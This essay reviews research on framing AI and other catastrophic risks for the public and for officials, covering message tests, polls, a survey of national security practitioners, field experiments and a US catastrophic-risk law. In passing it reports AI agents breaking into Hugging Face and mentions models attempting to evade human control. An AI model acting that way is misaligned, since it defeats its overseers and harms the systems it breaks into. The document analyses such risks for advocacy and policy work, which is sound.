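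The test is good evidence about which of these 18 messages Americans prefer, but weaker evidence about what would make them act. As in Dasandi and colleagues' climate survey, the scores only rank the messages against each other, and people predicted their own reactions rather than doing something such as signing a petition. The focus groups also complicate the result for jobs, because participants cared about their work but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

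Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme. Without one unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made somebody doubt what was real, the mental health theme would have scored about zero. Different wording might also have raised or lowered the score for existential risk. Weapons of mass destruction came third, ahead of two everyday harms, although they could kill enormous numbers of people. Respondents may therefore have disliked the unfamiliarity of the extinction messages more than the scale of the danger.

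The study's four authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risks. They know how to write a persuasive message but have a professional interest in public campaigns. The study tested only members of the public, not ministers or officials.

Polls show that far more people are afraid of AI than this ranking might suggest. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

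The polls and the message test are compatible. Everyone in the 73 percent could fear for human survival and still find a message about their job more compelling. People can also tell a pollster they are worried about a subject they otherwise seldom think about. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

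The message test may also be out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues thought extinction was hard to imagine partly because nobody had experienced anything like an AI system escaping control. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported growing public anxiety about out-of-control AI agents, including some that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If their explanation is right, these incidents should have made messages about losing control of AI more persuasive, and repeating the test would show whether they have.

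### Would rules on everyday harm reduce the larger risk?

A campaign about jobs and children might succeed without addressing the catastrophic risk. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, reports that child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda at the most recent G7 meeting. The ministers' declaration mentioned cyber-attacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but not loss of control.

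CeSIA also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. About a third contained the word "cyber", 15 contained "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover". Exact word searches miss other ways of raising the subject, and about 7 percent of the submissions expressed some concern about losing control of AI. Fewer than 1 percent explicitly mentioned existential risk.

Some of that silence comes from the advocates themselves. The essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI. The organisations named no specific risk because they feared that officials who disagreed about one would stop reading. Leaving out specific risks may help advocates get a first meeting, but officials who never hear about loss of control have no reason to write a rule about it.

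Trippenbach and colleagues reply that public attention creates "policy demand" for measures with wider uses. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator with the power and staff to inspect models can also look for other dangers. Their precedent is environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting political programme.

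They concede that politicians might stop at age limits or parental controls, which could calm the public without giving any regulator new powers. Similarly, many parents left the movement after the 1963 test ban. Concern about jobs may last longer than concern about fallout did, since no single law is likely to resolve it, but laws on retraining or redundancy pay would not make a model safer.

California's laws from the autumn of 2025 do not fit the reply well. The chatbot law did not require independent testing of models before release. Two weeks before signing it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a separate law on catastrophic risk, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. That law grew out of a catastrophic risk bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, not out of the campaign about children. Trippenbach and colleagues call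 mobilisation around everyday harms "necessary", which seems too strong if a state can pass such a law without it. They could fairly answer that the law relies mainly on disclosure, and that stricter rules would need more public pressure.

A child-safety law may also help with the larger danger, depending on what it requires. A rule that lets independent experts examine a model before release could help them find both harmful advice to teenagers and attempts to evade human control, although they would need different tests for each. A rule that makes a chatbot remind users every three hours that it is a machine would help only with the harmful advice.

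## What moves officials and legislators

Researchers usually test messages on the public because officials are few, busy and hard to recruit. The evidence on policymakers comes from a small number of interviews, surveys and experiments, and very little of it compares frames. The interviews and surveys did not test messages, and the experiments mostly varied other things, such as who sent a request or what voters wanted. The evidence is therefore more informative about other influences, which people can easily mistake for a framing effect. An official who agrees to a request may be responding to who sent it, when it arrived, what voters want or which bill includes it, regardless of how the problem is framed.

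### Choosing words for officials

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020 and covered the dangers of new technology over the next 50 to 100 years. Some interviewees were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups.

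One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and that officials who manage risk would find it "too far out". This person thought "tail end risk mitigation" might be closer to ideas that officials already used. Another, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, wanted to make the original phrase respectable and hoped that within three to five years someone could mention existential risk to a four-star general without looking like a "doomsday prepper".

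Switching to the term "tail end risk mitigation" changes the label more than the frame. In statistics, the tail of a distribution contains the rare, extreme outcomes, so the term still describes a rare disaster that officials should make less likely. But it may help people who manage ordinary risks recognise the work as theirs.

A UN official who worked on health security gave the example of a health ministry asking the treasury to pay for "preparedness". Treasury officials will want to know what that means and what return to expect, but they have no standard definition of the term. A request for 200 intensive-care beds and the nurses to staff them would be easier to cost. This problem is narrower than the choice between a health framing and a security framing, since both ministries can agree that a pandemic is a health problem and still fail to agree on a budget.

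An interviewee with high-level UN experience said that people can rarely make a difference once political positions have "crystallised", and saw more opportunity in shaping how people discuss a new issue. If so, advocates are decades late for nuclear weapons but may have had a good opportunity with AI around 2020. A senior government adviser thought that disasters create the opportunity, and predicted in late 2019 that countries would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something had gone wrong, as the United States had with homeland security after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

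In the most concrete success described in the interviews, an advocate persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that some catastrophic risks deserved more attention. The advocate then helped the aide change a small piece of wording in a directive, and a significant sum went to research on the ethics of the subject. The advocate said the member did not really care about or understand the issue. Access to one aide seems to have mattered more here than any message that could have persuaded a legislature.

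Nathan and Hyams interviewed sixteen people, too few to represent policymakers in general, and they do not claim otherwise. They started with trusted contacts and asked them to suggest others, so they probably reached people who were unusually willing to discuss catastrophe. The interviewees were also judging their own influence. One thought that a brief conversation might change how a future decision-maker saw the world, then added, "But I'll never know." Nobody tested whether "tail end risk mitigation" gets a better response than the phrase it was meant to replace.

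### An audience already inside the security frame

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, that asked detailed questions about an AI catastrophe. IST invited 350 national security practitioners and experts, and 111, including retired generals, completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87 percent had worked for the US government or still did, for a median of ten years. According to IST's online summary of the results, which has the same title, 47 percent had experience in the defence department, 36 percent in the State Department, and 17 percent in Congress or its support agencies.

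Many of these people took the possibility of losing control of AI seriously. The median respondent gave a 33 percent chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports this median as the share of respondents who expected it to happen.

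IST also asked about a catastrophe, defined as AI causing at least 10 million deaths. Forty percent of respondents thought there was at least a 5 percent chance of one by 2050. IST then asked for the highest risk they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61 percent gave an estimate of the risk "at or above" that limit. Because this figure includes people whose estimate equaled their limit, such as somebody who expected a 2 percent risk and would accept 2 percent, it does not show that most respondents thought the risk was already too high.

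They still worried most about enemies. When asked for the top three threats from advanced AI, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries, while 39 percent included people gradually handing over decisions to machines. A majority expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. An advocate who discusses loss of control with this audience can therefore expect some agreement, but the topic will compete for attention with a more familiar danger.

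Many respondents also supported limits on their own side. Ninety-six percent said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 70 percent supported a ban on autonomous military action, and 56 percent would ban lethal autonomous weapons that act without human authorisation. People who work in security evidently do not all think that safety requires more weapons or fewer rules. But a government that wants to keep its nuclear arsenal can easily accept the first of these limits, because it would not have to give up any warheads.

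The institutions these people worked for had other priorities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the defence department's AI strategy of January 2026: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy predates the survey, so the department was not ignoring its results, but the contrast suggests that persuading individual practitioners may not be enough. In the foreword, IST's chief executive and a retired Air Force general describe a gap between what the national security community believes and what its institutions do.

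Some respondents blamed a lack of independent expertise. One complained of "dependence on industry voices", and others said policymakers struggled to tell marketing from fact. If officials learn about AI mainly from the companies that sell it, giving them independent technical advice may help more than rewording a warning.

IST recruited through professional contacts, as Nathan and Hyams had, so people who already thought AI was important were probably more likely to answer. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Timing could also have affected the answers. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) points out that the survey closed just before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Repeating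 the survey now might produce higher estimates, but it would still show only what practitioners believe, because IST did not give different respondents different messages.

### Who sends the message, and when the benefits come

A field experiment comes closer to showing what changes an official's behaviour. In April 2021 Oxford Net Zero, a research programme at the University of Oxford, held an online seminar to help local politicians cut emissions. Pereira, Giger and colleagues, in *Encouraging politicians to act on climate*, randomly varied the invitations. The programme emailed 21,932 local officials in the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and France, and 5,298 opened the message. Three things differed between versions:

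- The sender was either a climate scientist or a local politician.
- The email stressed either an economic advantage in the recovery from the pandemic or secure jobs in the decades ahead.
- Some of the American and British invitations included figures on local support for climate action.

The researchers counted clicks on the links in each invitation. After the seminar, they also counted clicks on a link to join Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign in which local governments promise to reach net zero emissions.

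The researchers had expected politicians to respond best to another politician. But European officials were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click on the scientist's invitation than on the politician's. American officials seemed less likely to, although the overall difference could easily be due to chance. Among American Republicans, the scientist's invitation reduced the likelihood of clicking by 14.7 points compared with the politician's. This result fits the climate experiments in which American partisans reacted differently to different speakers, but it comes from a smaller exploratory analysis. Both senders were based in Britain, so some Americans may also have been reacting to a foreign expert.

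The time horizon mattered less. Officials who read the long-term argument clicked on about 0.09 fewer links on average, a result of borderline statistical significance that came mainly from the United States. Neither the sender nor the time horizon changed how many officials clicked on the Race to Zero link 19 days after the invitation.

Pereira and colleagues made both arguments economic so that only the time horizon would differ. Their results therefore do not show whether a mayor would respond better to a warning about asthma, energy security or residents' rights. Researchers could use the same design to test this if every email came from the same sender on the same day and made the same request.

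Such an experiment would need many politicians. Suppose 10 percent of them click on an ordinary invitation, and a different frame would raise this to 12.3 percent, a gain as large as the scientist's advantage in Europe. Researchers would need almost 3,000 politicians for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain, and the US Congress has 535 voting members. This is one reason for testing local officials, though the responses of councillors who decide on matters such as cycle lanes are a poor guide to those of defence ministers.

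### What voters want

The polling information produced the most interesting result. It had no clear effect on average, but American officials who received it paid more attention to what their own voters wanted. In the statistical model, the effect of including the polling depended on the percentage of local people who supported climate action:

change in the chance of clicking = −1.486 + 0.020 × local support

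With local support at 80 percent, the formula gives an increase of 11.4 percentage points. At 70 percent it gives a fall of about 9 points, and the two effects cancel at around 74 percent. Polling may therefore encourage officials whose voters are unusually supportive and give others a reason to ignore the invitation. A campaign that sent the same figures to everyone could lose in some places what it gained in others. Pereira and colleagues found no such effect in Britain, where the figures covered larger areas and may have seemed less relevant.

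Public support seems to have less influence on votes in a legislature, which can end a career, than on whether officials click on an email, which carries no risk. In *Frequent pro-climate messaging does not predict pro-climate voting by United States legislators*, Wynes, Dickau and colleagues (2022) collected 401,539 tweets that 518 members of Congress posted in the six months before the 2020 election. They classified 4,881 as favouring climate action and 138 as opposing it, then compared each member's messages with their votes on climate issues.

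Members' party predicted their votes far better than how often they posted in favour of climate action did. Once the researchers accounted for party and local opinion, frequent posting was not a significant predictor. A few Republicans posted often about climate change but rarely or never voted for measures to address it, while many Democrats consistently voted for such measures but hardly mentioned the subject.

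Local support for climate action did not guarantee legislators' votes either. Seventy Republicans represented places where more than 55 percent of people thought Congress should do more about global warming, yet cast no votes for climate action in the two years studied. Wynes and colleagues suggest that legislators may misjudge their voters, or that polls may overstate how much voters want action. Members also have reason to fear a primary challenger. Most voters in a Republican primary may oppose climate action even where a small majority of the district supports it.

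The research concerns what legislators say rather than what advocates say to them. Democrats used the word "health" 405 times in tweets about climate change. A campaign for a health frame could count that as a success, but Democrats who never used the word may have voted exactly the same way.

### Public opinion and nuclear weapons

Most voters think less about defence policy, and officials may not share their views on it. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, found substantial differences between British parliamentarians and citizens. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, attributes such differences partly to the fact that most people know little about nuclear weapons and seldom think about them.

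Public opinion could still influence officials who disagree with it. Michal Smetana, Lauren Sukin, Marek Vranka and Stephen Herzog tested this in an experiment published in November 2025. They surveyed 103 members of the British parliament and 826 government employees in policy roles, 406 of them British and 420 American. Each respondent imagined advising the prime minister or president in a crisis. Most also read about an invented poll in which the public either supported or opposed using nuclear weapons. A third of the government employees saw no poll, and their answers generally fell between those of the two groups that did.

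In one scenario, Iran had used missiles and chemical weapons to kill thousands of people, including 4,700 British or American troops. Respondents could advise a nuclear or a conventional response. Some read that 81 percent of the public supported using nuclear weapons, and others read that 81 percent opposed it. In another scenario, Pakistan had used nuclear weapons against Indian forces, and respondents judged whether India's leader would want to retaliate in kind. Some read that 82 percent of Indians supported nuclear retaliation, and others read that 82 percent opposed it.

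| Respondents | Would advise a nuclear strike on Iran: public opposed | Public in favour | Thought India would choose nuclear retaliation: public opposed | Public in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government employees | 34% | 57% | 61% | 82% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% | 58% | 83% |
| British parliamentarians | 19% | 35% | 64% | 77% |

The parliamentarians' change on Iran was as large as the change among British government employees, but it just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, probably because there were so few parliamentarians. Other researchers have found differences of 15 to 19 points when they told Israeli legislators, British parliamentarians or American officers that the public supported a conventional military operation.

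The poll made less difference when North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. Support for a nuclear response was 9 to 11 points higher when the public wanted one, but only the result for British government employees was statistically significant. Officials may think military considerations matter more once a nuclear war has begun.

These effects are large compared with those in the climate experiments, but the polls were also extreme. A real government would seldom see support swing from 19 to 81 percent, and an official in a real crisis would hear from generals and allies as well as pollsters. The government employees came from an online survey platform, and most would never advise on a nuclear strike. Still, they reacted to the polls even though civil servants do not stand for election, perhaps because they regard public support as part of what makes a decision legitimate or workable.

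This result offers campaigners some encouragement because it suggests that changing public opinion is worthwhile even when only a few people make the decision. But a public that wants revenge could also make officials more willing to use nuclear weapons. The experiment concerned the use of these weapons and did not test whether public support for giving them up would persuade anyone to do so. It led to an exchange between Herzog and Florian Eblenkamp of ICAN, which appears in PRCP's *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article “Atomic Responsiveness”*.

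These officials followed a poll about nuclear war, unlike the Republicans who voted against local majorities on climate change. The strength of opinion may explain much of the difference. Politicians can more easily ignore a 55 percent majority for "doing more" about one issue among dozens than an 81 percent majority on the only question of the day. Japan's ministers have stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty despite a large majority for joining, and presumably do not expect to lose an election over it.

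### A law inside the defence bill

Legislators sometimes pass a law about catastrophic risk without much pressure from voters. In June 2022 two American senators, the Republican Rob Portman and the Democrat Gary Peters, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. They presented it as a way to prepare the government for catastrophic risks to national security. Neither chamber passed it as a separate bill, but Congress included a version in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which President Joe Biden signed on 23 December 2022.

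*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the defence bill as one of the few "must-pass" bills Congress considers each year. Members who dislike one section rarely vote against the whole bill, because it also authorises military pay, equipment and operations. The House approved the 2022 bill by 350 votes to 80 and the Senate by 83 to 11. Those majorities do not show how many members supported the section on catastrophic risk or had read it.

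*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has also come through the defence bill. The bill that became law in December 2025 ran to 1,259 pages.

Being part of a bill that has to pass can help measures with very different frames. The 2022 defence bill that carried this measure also contained a long act on harbours, dams and flood control. The law that revived compensation for Americans harmed by nuclear tests, which survivors had sought as a matter of justice, passed inside a much larger budget bill. Security language may have made the 2022 measure easier to include, since national security seems to belong in a defence bill, but there is no identical bill about public health to compare it with.

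The bill had other advantages. Peters chaired the Senate's homeland security committee and Portman was its senior Republican, so they had influence over the final text, and neither party could dismiss the bill as the other's project. The COVID-19 pandemic had recently shown what a global disaster could do. Portman was also about to retire, and the bill would have expired if it had not passed by early January 2023. No mass movement was demanding the law, so pressure from constituents probably had little to do with its passage.

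Congress passed the Act with "global catastrophic risk" in its title, which counts against the interviewee's view that talk of such risk frightened senior leaders. It does not prove the interviewee wrong, because the Act passed as part of the defence bill and its supporters did not need to persuade most members. The episode looks more like the congressional aide's account, in which a few well-placed people agreed on some wording and the rest of the legislature did not object.

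The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. It covers severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from new technology. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to assess these risks and report to Congress within a year, then every ten years. They also had to add to federal disaster plans a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, and test that strategy in a national exercise.

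The assessment is the main public result so far. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, published it for the department in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. They examined six hazards, including AI, and concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

Congress gave two agencies a lasting duty to study the subject, which is more than most campaigns on catastrophic risk have achieved. But it did not require any department to make a catastrophe less likely. FEMA had to plan how civilians would survive a nuclear war, while other parts of the same defence bill authorised spending on new nuclear missiles and submarines.
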